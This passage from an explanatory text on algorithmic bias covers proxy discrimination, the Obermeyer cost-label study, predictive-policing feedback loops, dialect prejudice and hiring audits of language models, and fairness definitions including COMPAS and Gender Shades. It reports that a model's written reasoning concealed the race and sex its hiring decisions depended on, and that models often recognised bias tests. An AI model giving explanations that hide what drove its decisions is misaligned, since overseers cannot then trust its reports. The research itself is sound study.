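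The programs also differed in how they handled judgement. The Act contains vague conditions, such as being of good character, which the group did not try to define. Their program gave qualified answers, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character, and left a person to judge his character. The program at St George's converted the assessors' judgements into points. Sergot and colleagues never meant their program to become a working system and tested it on only a limited number of cases, so its unequal rule probably affected nobody.

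### What happens when the names are removed

Deleting the surname before scoring would not have been enough to fix the St George's program, because the school also inferred race from place of birth. Removing a protected attribute from a learned model can also be insufficient, because when builders refit the model, the penalty can shift onto a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the attribute.

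Suppose 1,000 past applicants have equally good grades. The assessors added 15 penalty points for every non-European name and ignored place of birth. The builders remove the names and fit a model that predicts the penalty from place of birth alone. If the model minimises squared error, it will predict the average penalty for each birthplace. Of the 160 applicants born abroad, 120 have non-European names, so their average penalty is 15 × 120/160, or about 11.3 points. Of the 840 born in Britain, 80 have non-European names, so their average is 15 × 80/840, or about 1.4 points.

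| Applicants | Number | Assessors' penalty | Model's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-European name, born abroad | 120 | 15 | 11.3 |
| Non-European name, born in Britain | 80 | 15 | 1.4 |
| European name, born abroad | 40 | 0 | 11.3 |
| European name, born in Britain | 760 | 0 | 1.4 |

The model penalises applicants for being born abroad, which the assessors never did. Removing the names cut the average gap between people with non-European and European names from 15 points to 5.4, but the 120 applicants in the top row still receive most of the original penalty. The model also penalises people the assessors did not, such as a British soldier's daughter who was born in Cyprus.

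Adding inputs usually makes the problem worse, because several weak proxies can combine into a strong one. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a company discovering that 90 per cent of the people who drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987 have dark skin. A company that wanted to discriminate could use that combination to hide the discrimination. Training could also produce a model that uses the combination without anyone intending to discriminate, because it helps to predict biased labels.

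Reuters reported in October 2018 that Amazon had encountered this problem with a recruiting tool. Starting in 2014, its engineers developed models that rated job applicants from one to five stars, using ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The models learned to mark down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. The engineers corrected the terms they had found but could not be sure that the models would not pick up others, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. According to Reuters's sources, recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. Newer hiring software built on language models has also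 been tested for similar bias.

### Predicting cost instead of need

A model can also be unfair when its labels are accurate but measure the wrong thing. Many American hospitals run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and easier access to appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals and insurers use software to choose the patients who need them most.

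Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a widely used product of this kind. They compared its risk scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically put forward anyone whose score was above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The software did not use race as an input, yet at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients also tended to have worse laboratory results and less well-controlled blood pressure and diabetes than White patients with the same score.

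The cause was the label the software was built to predict, which was each patient's cost in the coming year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they found it harder to get care. Low spending therefore made some very sick people look healthy. In an invented example, White patients cost $2,000 a year for each chronic illness, Black patients cost $1,600, and the programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000. A White patient then needs four illnesses to qualify and a Black patient needs five, even if the model predicts every cost perfectly.

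Obermeyer and colleagues fitted new models to the same data, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which confirmed the problem in its own national data on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a target that combined predicted cost with predicted health, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

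This repair was unusually successful, but the new target is still a proxy. A count of chronic illnesses depends on doctors having diagnosed them, so it can miss people who rarely see a doctor. The sickest patients are not always the ones a care programme would help most. To predict the benefit, the builders would need to know how similar patients fared with and without the programme, but ordinary records show each patient's outcome only with it or only without it. The same gap in the records made the asthma rule dangerous.

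Cost was an understandable target because cost data are easy to obtain and recorded in the same way everywhere, and because these programmes are partly meant to save money. Journalists identified the product as Impact Pro, made by Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. Optum replied that the cost prediction was only one of many pieces of information the product offered for choosing patients. Within days of the study, New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth demanding that it stop using the software unless it could show that the software did not discriminate. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. That requirement might not cover a model that predicted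 cost from past bills alone, but the rule's general ban on discrimination would still apply.

### When predictions create their own evidence

Labels can also depend on what a system did earlier. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe a 2013 finding that Google searches for African-American-sounding names brought up more advertisements suggesting an arrest record than searches for white-sounding names did. They presume that the advertising system learned from users' clicks. If so, it showed more of the advertisements that people had clicked, which gave people more chances to click them.

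Police records can form a loop of this kind. Suppose two districts, A and B, each have 100 crimes a month. Residents report 20 of them in each district, and a patrol finds another 10 in whichever district it visits. By chance, the existing records show 22 crimes in A and 20 in B, so a program that sends the patrol where more crime is on record sends it to A. That month the police record 30 crimes in A and 20 in B. The program keeps sending the patrol to A, and after a year the records show 382 crimes in A and 260 in B. An official who checked the program against the records would conclude that it had been right every month.

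Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled predictive policing as random draws from an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each district. The police draw a ball, patrol the matching district, and return the ball to the urn. If they find a crime, they also add another ball of the same colour. When the districts have equal crime, the patrols settle into a split that depends mostly on luck in the early draws. When one district has even slightly more crime, it eventually gets nearly all the patrols.

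Their remedy is to count a discovery for less in a district that already gets a lot of patrols. If A gets 80 per cent of patrols and B gets 20, the program adds a ball for only 20 per cent of the crimes that patrols find in A, but for 80 per cent of those they find in B. When the two districts have equal crime, and patrols find one at rate $r$, the expected additions are

$$0.8 \times 0.2 \times r = 0.2 \times 0.8 \times r$$

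Both colours then grow at the same rate, and A's early lead gradually disappears.

These are models, and the evidence from real cities is harder to interpret. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran the published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial program that predicts where crime will occur, on Oakland's police records of drug crime. Survey data suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the recorded crimes were concentrated in a few poorer, mostly non-white areas. The algorithm would have sent officers back to those areas, targeting Black residents at about twice the rate of white ones. When Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would find 20 per cent more crime wherever they went, the algorithm's predictions increasingly favoured the areas it had already chosen.

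PredPol's defenders objected that the company did not use its program to predict drug offences. It concentrated on crimes such as burglary and car theft, which the police usually learn about from victims. This is a substantial objection, because in the example of the two districts, a program that used only residents' reports would count 20 crimes a month in each, and the loop would never start. But the objection holds only if victims are equally willing to report crimes everywhere. In *The Effect of Differential Victim Crime Reporting on Predictive Policing Systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) used survey data from Bogotá to simulate a program based on victims' reports. The program missed some high-crime districts where people seldom went to the police, and sent too many patrols to places where victims reported crimes more often.

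In a field experiment in Los Angeles, officers received patrol areas chosen by the algorithm on some days and by human crime analysts on others, in random order. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) associated patrols guided by the algorithm with an average fall in crime of 7.4 per cent, and found no significant effect from those guided by analysts. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of people arrested on algorithm days and analyst days.

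Brantingham and Mohler helped found PredPol, so they had a stake in the result, but random assignment makes the comparison fairly convincing. The comparison was narrow, though, because the analysts also worked from police records. If both methods sent officers to the same over-policed areas, the trial would find no difference between them. It also compared days, so it was poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop that builds up over months or years.

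In 2021 the news sites The Markup and Gizmodo analysed 5.9 million PredPol crime predictions for 38 places in the United States. In most of these places, the neighbourhoods with the most predictions had more Black and Latino residents and lower incomes than those with the fewest. Bias, real differences in crime or both could explain this pattern. Distinguishing between them would require a measure of crime that does not depend on police records, such as a victim survey, but few cities have one detailed enough to compare neighbourhoods.

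## Bias in language models

The admissions program at St George's and the recruiting tool at Amazon both copied past decisions about applicants. A language model has no such decisions to copy in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, where the only label is the next token in a text. The model learns which words tend to occur together, and some of those patterns reflect prejudice.

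### Testing associations between words

Researchers first measured these patterns in word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents one word. Training adjusts the numbers until words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, on a scale from −1 to 1.

In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published the Word Embedding Association Test in *Science*. As *Bias in AI systems* explains, it measures the cosine similarity between target words, such as male and female names, and attribute words, such as those for career and family. If $A$ is the set of career words and $B$ the set of family words, each name $w$ gets a score:

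$$s(w) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

The test then compares the male names, $X$, with the female names, $Y$:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in X} s(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y} s(y)}{\text{standard deviation of } s \text{ over all the names}}$$

Suppose the male names have an average similarity of 0.45 to career words and 0.25 to family words, while the female names average 0.30 and 0.40. Each group's average score is its career similarity minus its family similarity, which is 0.20 for the male names and −0.10 for the female names, so the gap is 0.30. If the standard deviation of the scores is 0.2, the effect size is 1.5, which is very large.

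Caliskan and her co-authors used word vectors that other researchers had fitted to a huge collection of web pages. Male names were closer than female names to career words, with an effect size of 1.81. European American names were closer than African American names to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.41. Psychologists had found the same associations in people by timing how fast they sorted words into pairs of categories. The vectors also accurately reflected employment patterns, with a correlation of 0.90 between how strongly an occupation was associated with women and the share of American workers in that occupation who were women.

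That last result makes it hard to treat every such association as an error. A vector that puts "nurse" close to "she" correctly reflects who works as a nurse, and it causes unfairness only if a program uses it to judge a particular man or woman. The 2017 test involved no decisions about people, but Wilson and Caliskan later tested three embedding models, which represent whole documents as vectors, on matching résumés to jobs. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models favoured female-associated names in only 11.1 per cent of cases.

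### What each stage of training can add or hide

Much of the research on prejudice in language models concerns African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, note that pretraining text from the web includes parodies of AAE. Developers filter this text for quality and toxicity before training. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, cite evidence that the filters disproportionately remove genuine AAE, which makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of documents in major collections. Filtering intended to make a model less offensive could therefore reduce the number of ordinary examples of the dialect in its training data.

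After pretraining, developers train the model on requests paired with good answers, a step called instruction tuning. Then people compare alternative answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Often a second model, called a reward model, is trained to predict these preferences and does most of the scoring. Human feedback can remove openly racist answers because raters reject them. But someone who reads one answer at a time can't tell that the model would have answered differently if the user had written in another dialect. The scoring can also introduce bias. Haq and Saldías cite a study in which reward models often gave lower scores to text in African American English (AAE).

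Haq and Saldías found signs that explicit mentions of identity trigger models' safety training. They tested two small open-weight models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, on prompts about topics such as race and religion. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be a Black man, but they almost never refused requests written in African American English. Their answers to these requests were more negative in tone, especially about politics and religion.

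### The same message in two dialects

Hofmann and colleagues published their main results in *Nature* as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE) and a translation of each into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each version into a prompt that didn't mention race, such as "A person who says … tends to be", and recorded the probability the model gave various adjectives as the next word.

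Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), who reused the method in *Aligning to What?*, give the score for an adjective $t$ as

$$q(t) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(t \mid \text{tweet } i \text{ in AAE})}{p(t \mid \text{tweet } i \text{ in standard English})}$$

If "lazy" has a probability of 2 per cent after the AAE version and 1 per cent after the other, that pair adds log 2, or 0.69. A positive average means the model associates the adjective more with AAE.

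Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that GPT-4 associated most strongly with African American English (AAE) were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named African Americans, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The models also matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs. Cook, soldier and guard were among the jobs they associated most with the dialect, and psychologist, professor and economist were among those they associated least.

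In hypothetical trials where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models returned a conviction 68.7 per cent of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they selected death over life imprisonment in 27.7 per cent of cases for African American English and 22.8 per cent for standard English. No court decides cases this way, so the rates mean little. The gaps are still good evidence of prejudice, because the pattern was similar whether or not the tweets in the two dialects had the same meaning. Tests with Appalachian English and garbled text also suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing didn't explain the results.

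The researchers then compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had received human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of open stereotypes about African Americans rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. The favourability of dialect stereotypes did not change significantly (−1.15 to −1.03). Hofmann and colleagues concluded that human feedback widens the gap between open and hidden prejudice. That is true of these two models, but the gap widened because the open stereotypes became more favourable.

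GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may differ in other ways too. Barnhart and colleagues ran a better-controlled test by applying three kinds of preference training to the same model, Llama 3 8B, and measuring it before and after. With one method, the scores for personality traits rose by 0.175 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.031. Nearly every trait's score rose by about the same amount, so the order of the traits hardly changed. Instruction tuning beforehand made the associations even harder to shift. The training runs were fairly short and the models small, so a developer with better data might shift the associations more.

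Newer models still show prejudice against African American English (AAE). In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about short texts. When the same self-introduction was in AAE, the models rated the writer as hireable less often, by 30.5 percentage points on average, and all 19 showed a drop. In a separate experiment with names, all 19 rated people with Black names as more hireable, by 3.1 points on average, though 18 also rated them as less self-disciplined. Törnberg suspects that developers corrected the form of hiring bias that outsiders could most easily check. That fits the results, but he didn't have the developers' training data, and the dialect test used only 15 pairs of introductions.

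Language models can show more dialect prejudice when they compare texts directly. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate tweets matched across two dialects on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes were about 52 per cent larger on average when it rated both versions together than when it rated them separately. Employers also compare candidates side by side when they draw up a shortlist. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions the same score. This narrowed the gap for half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately but widened it for others, and the results were inconsistent when it rated tweets together.

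### What résumé audits have found

In a résumé audit, researchers change the name on an application, and sometimes other signs of identity, while keeping the qualifications the same. Economists developed the method to test human employers. In one experiment with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered the chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points, according to Keita and colleagues.

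Two other large audits of language models appeared in 2026. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to invite applicants for a phone interview. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The table lists these two with Keita and colleagues' audit and three earlier ones. For the earlier audits, it relies on summaries in Keita and colleagues' paper and in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026).

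| Audit | Task | Sample | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues, 2024 | Writing hiring emails | 820 prompt templates | White over Hispanic applicants, depending on the template |
| Nghiem and colleagues, 2024 | Choosing candidates and setting salaries | Over 750,000 prompts | White women; salaries differed by up to 5% |
| An and colleagues, 2025 | Scoring résumés | About 361,000 résumés | Women; Black men scored lower |
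| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no to an interview | 24,024 Black–White pairs per model | 2023 model: White by 2.1 points, men by 1.9. Later models: no clear gap, or Black by up to 3.0 and women by up to 5.8 |
| Keita and colleagues | Estimating salaries | 2,484 résumés in 12 versions, five models | Men, by 1.0–2.8% |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Rating, deciding and ranking | 40,726 requests, five models | No reliable difference |

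Gao and colleagues interpret their results as a reversal between generations of models. Only one of their 14 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, dates from 2023, so the evidence about the older generation is weak. The evidence that later models do not generally favour White names in this task is much stronger, because none of the other 13 favoured them to a significant extent.

A small average gap can hide a large number of changed decisions. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, so the gap was

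$$\frac{953 - 443}{24{,}024} = 2.1\%$$

For Llama 3.1 8B the gap was 3.0 points in favour of Black applicants, but the two applicants got different decisions in 3,643 pairs, or 15 per cent. Most of those differences cancelled out in the average. An applicant could still lose an interview because of their name, even if the names in that group did well overall.

### Why the audits disagree

Studies disagree about bias only partly because they test different models. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two résumé audits of the same version of ChatGPT, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias while the other found none.

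An audit's result can depend heavily on what the auditors change besides the name. In Keita and colleagues' main test, the male and female versions of a résumé also differed in wording. One man was a "technical lead" and his female counterpart a "people manager", which an employer might reasonably regard as different jobs. The researchers therefore repeated the test on 300 résumés, using identical descriptions for both versions. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of the four models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they acted as a senior expert. Where the effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap in the main test.

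Names also carry other information, such as class and nationality. Vohra and Ravikiran used five names for each combination of race and sex, so a few unusual names could influence a result, although they checked for this by leaving out each name in turn. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 different full names per group.

The wording of a job advertisement can reverse the direction of a model's racial bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that models favoured non-White candidates when an advertisement used inclusive language, and penalised them when it used coded language about cultural fit. An audit that pools both kinds of advertisement could find no overall bias because the opposing biases could cancel out.

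The decision rule also affects the size of the gap. Suppose two groups' scores follow the same bell curve, except that a model adds a tenth of a standard deviation to the favoured group's scores. If the employer interviews everyone above the other group's average, 54 per cent of the favoured group and 50 per cent of the other group get interviews. If the bar is high enough that only 10 per cent of the other group pass, 11.9 per cent of the favoured group do. The gap in percentage points is smaller, but the favoured group's chances are now 19 per cent higher than the other group's, up from 8 per cent.

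Vohra and Ravikiran found no reliable demographic effect in any of 36 planned comparisons after correcting for the number of tests. Without that correction, 36 tests at the usual 5 per cent level would produce about two false positives by chance. They did find that a candidate listed first gained 0.11 places in a ranking, at least as much as they found for any racial group. Rewording the instructions at first seemed to turn a small advantage for Black applicants into a disadvantage, but the two groups had been attached to different applications. The effect disappeared when the researchers compared the same applications.

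### When anti-bias instructions failed

Employers can tell a model not to discriminate, and earlier studies had found that this worked. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether it still worked when the prompt was more like one a real employer might use.

The researchers took résumés from an information technology category and changed the names to signal race and sex. Each prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed explanation of fair hiring. In the simple version, these instructions nearly eliminated bias. The realistic version added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. Some prompts also included an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

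Adding the details from Meta's careers page to the prompt raised the gap in interview rates for Mistral Small 24B from 2 to 11 percentage points. The gap was between 6 and 9 points for the commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash when they answered only yes or no. Asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10 per cent of candidates. Wherever bias appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

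Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gap, but when they removed it, the gap stayed about the same. They don't have a full explanation, so it is hard to predict which other details would cause the instructions to fail.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. The researchers examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or sex, and none of the explanations mentioned either. An employer who checked the explanations for signs of discrimination would have found none.

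Vohra and Ravikiran's reassuring results don't show that newer models have overcome this problem. Their prompts were minimal, and Karvonen and Marks had also found very little bias with simple prompts.

### Correcting the model's internal representation

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the information about race and sex from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They used a separate set of artificial examples to find how these numbers differed between, for example, texts about White and Black people. The method has four steps at each layer of the network:

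1. Average the activations for each group, giving $r_+$ and $r_-$.
2. Subtract one average from the other, adjust for how much each number normally varies, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, $u$, that tracks race.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, $b = \tfrac{1}{2}(r_+ \cdot u + r_- \cdot u)$.
4. While the model reads a résumé, move every activation $v$ to the midpoint:

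$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

If the groups' averages along the direction are 4 and 2, the midpoint is 3. A résumé at 4.6 moves down by 1.6, and one at 2.2 moves up by 0.8. Both end up at 3, so the model can no longer distinguish them along that direction. The same procedure is repeated for sex, using a second direction.

In four open-weight models, a correction built from artificial examples usually reduced the gap to under 1 percentage point and always to below 2.5. It also worked when the résumé gave no name but mentioned membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or at Georgetown or Emory. Deleting names would not have helped with those résumés. It is encouraging that the correction carried over to real résumés.

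The correction lowered some models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7 points, while Mistral Small 24B lost only 0.1. A cruder version, which set the values to zero instead of the midpoint, damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they couldn't give valid answers.

An employer can use this method only with access to the model's internal computations, which commercial services usually don't provide. Karvonen and Marks tested only Black and White candidates and only men and women. They didn't test dialect, and their prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions. The method removes only differences along the chosen directions, so a model could still use information about race that it represents in some other way. A correction that suits hiring might also do harm in medicine, where race or sex can be relevant to a diagnosis.

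### How developers test for bias

Developers publish some bias results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4, both from 2025, report scores on BBQ, a question-answering test that Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. A typical question describes two people from different groups and asks which one did something stereotypical. In the ambiguous version, the right answer is that there isn't enough information. Another version supplies the missing fact, to test whether the model uses it even when it contradicts the stereotype.

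For ambiguous questions, the bias score is

$$(1 - \text{accuracy}) \times \left(2 \times \frac{\text{stereotyped answers}}{\text{answers naming a person}} - 1\right)$$

Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 ambiguous questions right and names a person in the other 50, following the stereotype 40 times and going against it 10 times. Its score is its error rate, 0.05, multiplied by 0.6, the share of errors that follow the stereotype minus the share that go against it. That gives 3 per cent. A model with only 10 errors would score 1 per cent even if all of them followed the stereotype. The score therefore rewards models for not guessing when information is missing. Not guessing is useful in conversation, but a model screening job applicants usually has to choose someone.

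BBQ also names the groups openly, so it can't detect dialect prejudice. Haq and Saldías describe work by Bai and colleagues in which models such as GPT-4 showed little or no bias on standard tests but had clear implicit associations, most strongly about race. Models can also often identify the purpose of a test when it is obvious. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models applications that were identical except for the name, and later asked what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time.

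A bias score near zero could mean either that the model is fair or that the test is too weak to detect bias. Developers could check the test's sensitivity by adding a known bias and seeing whether they can detect it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with rankings. When they added a difference of 0.50 places between groups, they measured 0.48, but they couldn't reliably distinguish differences of 0.10 or less from zero.

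## Measuring and correcting unequal treatment of groups

Any test for bias depends on a definition of fair treatment. By 1971, psychologists studying exams and hiring tests had found that several reasonable definitions conflict with one another. Computer scientists rediscovered the problem about 45 years later.

### Test fairness from 1966 to 1976

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by employers and by universities that took federal money, so people began asking whether their tests discriminated. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces the research that followed. Anne Cleary proposed fitting a single line that predicts students' college grades from their test scores. She considered the test biased against a group if the line consistently predicted lower grades than the group's members earned. Cleary compared SAT scores with grades at three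 colleges and found little evidence of bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned.

Thorndike argued in 1971 that fairness depends on how an institution uses test scores. He wanted the number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed, to be the same in every group. If 400 applicants from one group and 200 from another would do the job well, and the employer has 300 places, it should take 200 from the first group and 100 from the second.

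The same year, Darlington put these definitions into a common form. Let $\rho_{AR}$ be the correlation between group membership and test score, $\rho_{AY}$ between group membership and outcome, and $\rho_{RY}$ between test score and outcome. The last column gives the value of $\rho_{AR}$ that each definition requires when $\rho_{AY}$ is 0.2 and $\rho_{RY}$ is 0.5.

| Definition of a fair test | Required $\rho_{AR}$ | Example |
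|---|---|---|
| Cleary: one line predicts well for every group | $\rho_{AY} / \rho_{RY}$ | 0.4 |
| Thorndike: selection in proportion to success | $\rho_{AY}$ | 0.2 |
| Group has no effect on score among people with the same outcome | $\rho_{AY} \times \rho_{RY}$ | 0.1 |
| Score unrelated to group | 0 | 0 |

One test can't have four different correlations with group membership. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions agree only if the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is unrelated to group. Cleary's definition also, oddly, allows a test that predicts less well to differ more between groups. If $\rho_{RY}$ falls to 0.25, the permitted correlation with group membership doubles to 0.8.

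By 1976 researchers had defined most of the fairness criteria now used in machine learning, but the work then largely stopped. Several of them had concluded that each definition contained a value judgement that statistics couldn't settle. Petersen and Novick wanted institutions to state how much they valued equal opportunity and then maximise the total benefit. This would have made the value judgement explicit, though someone would still have had to choose the numbers. In 2001 Nancy Cole, who had proposed one of the criteria in 1973, called the results "ultimately disappointing".

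### Equal selection, equal errors and equal predictive value

Suppose a program makes a yes-or-no decision about each person. Let $A$ be the person's group, $D$ the decision (1 for yes) and $Y$ the true outcome (1 if the predicted event happens). Most current definitions of group fairness require one of these quantities to be the same for groups $a$ and $b$:

- **Selection rate.** The program says yes to the same share of each group: $P(D=1 \mid A=a) = P(D=1 \mid A=b)$.
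- **Error rates.** Among people for whom the event doesn't happen, the program wrongly says yes to the same share of each group. This is the false positive rate (FPR), $P(D=1 \mid Y=0, A)$. Among people for whom it does happen, the program misses the same share, which is the false negative rate (FNR), $P(D=0 \mid Y=1, A)$.
- **Predictive value.** Among people who get a yes, the event happens to the same share of each group. This is the positive predictive value (PPV), $P(Y=1 \mid D=1, A)$.

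Requiring equal selection rates across groups doesn't ensure that a program predicts accurately. An employer could meet the requirement by picking the best tenth of male applicants and a random tenth of female applicants. A perfect predictor would violate it if the predicted outcome were more common in one group.

Equal error rates and equal predictive value are both calculated as if the recorded outcome $Y$ were correct. A program that perfectly copied the assessors' decisions at St George's would therefore pass both tests if an auditor used those decisions as $Y$.

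### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Some American courts use it when deciding whom to release before trial. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. They treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

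Among defendants with no new charges, COMPAS had flagged 45 per cent of Black people and 23 per cent of white people. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28 per cent of Black people and 48 per cent of white people as low risk. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that its scores meant much the same for both groups. In ProPublica's own data, 63 per cent of flagged Black defendants and 59 per cent of flagged white defendants had reoffended.

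Both sides had measured correctly. ProPublica compared error rates and Northpointe compared predictive values, and the groups had different base rates, with new charges for about 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white ones. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) why this forces a conflict. Let $p$ be the base rate. As shares of the whole group, correct flags make up $p(1-FNR)$ and false flags $(1-p)FPR$. The predictive value is the correct flags divided by all flags:

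$$PPV = \frac{p(1-FNR)}{p(1-FNR) + (1-p)FPR}$$

Solving for the false positive rate gives

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR)$$

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. The table shows an invented case with 1,200 people in each group, a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35.

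| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 600 | 480 |
| Reoffend and flagged | 390 | 312 |
| Don't reoffend | 600 | 720 |
| Don't reoffend but flagged | 260 | 208 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

No adjustment to the program can equalise all three numbers unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, much the same exceptions that Darlington had found. (Strictly, it's enough for the program to make no false positives, even if it misses some people.)

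Each side has good arguments for its measure. A judge who reads a score needs it to mean the same thing for every defendant, which favours equal predictive value. But someone who is not going to reoffend has a strong complaint if belonging to one group makes a wrong flag nearly twice as likely. One objection to this complaint is that false positive rates depend on who else is in the group. If the police began arresting many very low-risk white people, the white false positive rate would fall without COMPAS treating anyone differently.

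Both measures also rely on records of new charges, which reflect whom the police arrest as well as who reoffends. The formula shows that a court can't meet every standard of fairness at once, but the court still has to decide which errors matter most.

### Gender Shades

Comparing groups requires disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting performance for each group as well as the average. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, and showed that an average can hide large differences between groups. Existing test collections contained mostly lighter-skinned faces, so they gathered photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and classified each person's skin on a dermatologists' scale. The table gives the error rates.

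| Program | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Splitting the results by skin type alone would have been misleading for Face++, which did about equally well on darker- and lighter-skinned men. Nearly all of its difficulty was with darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on newer versions and found that all three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points.

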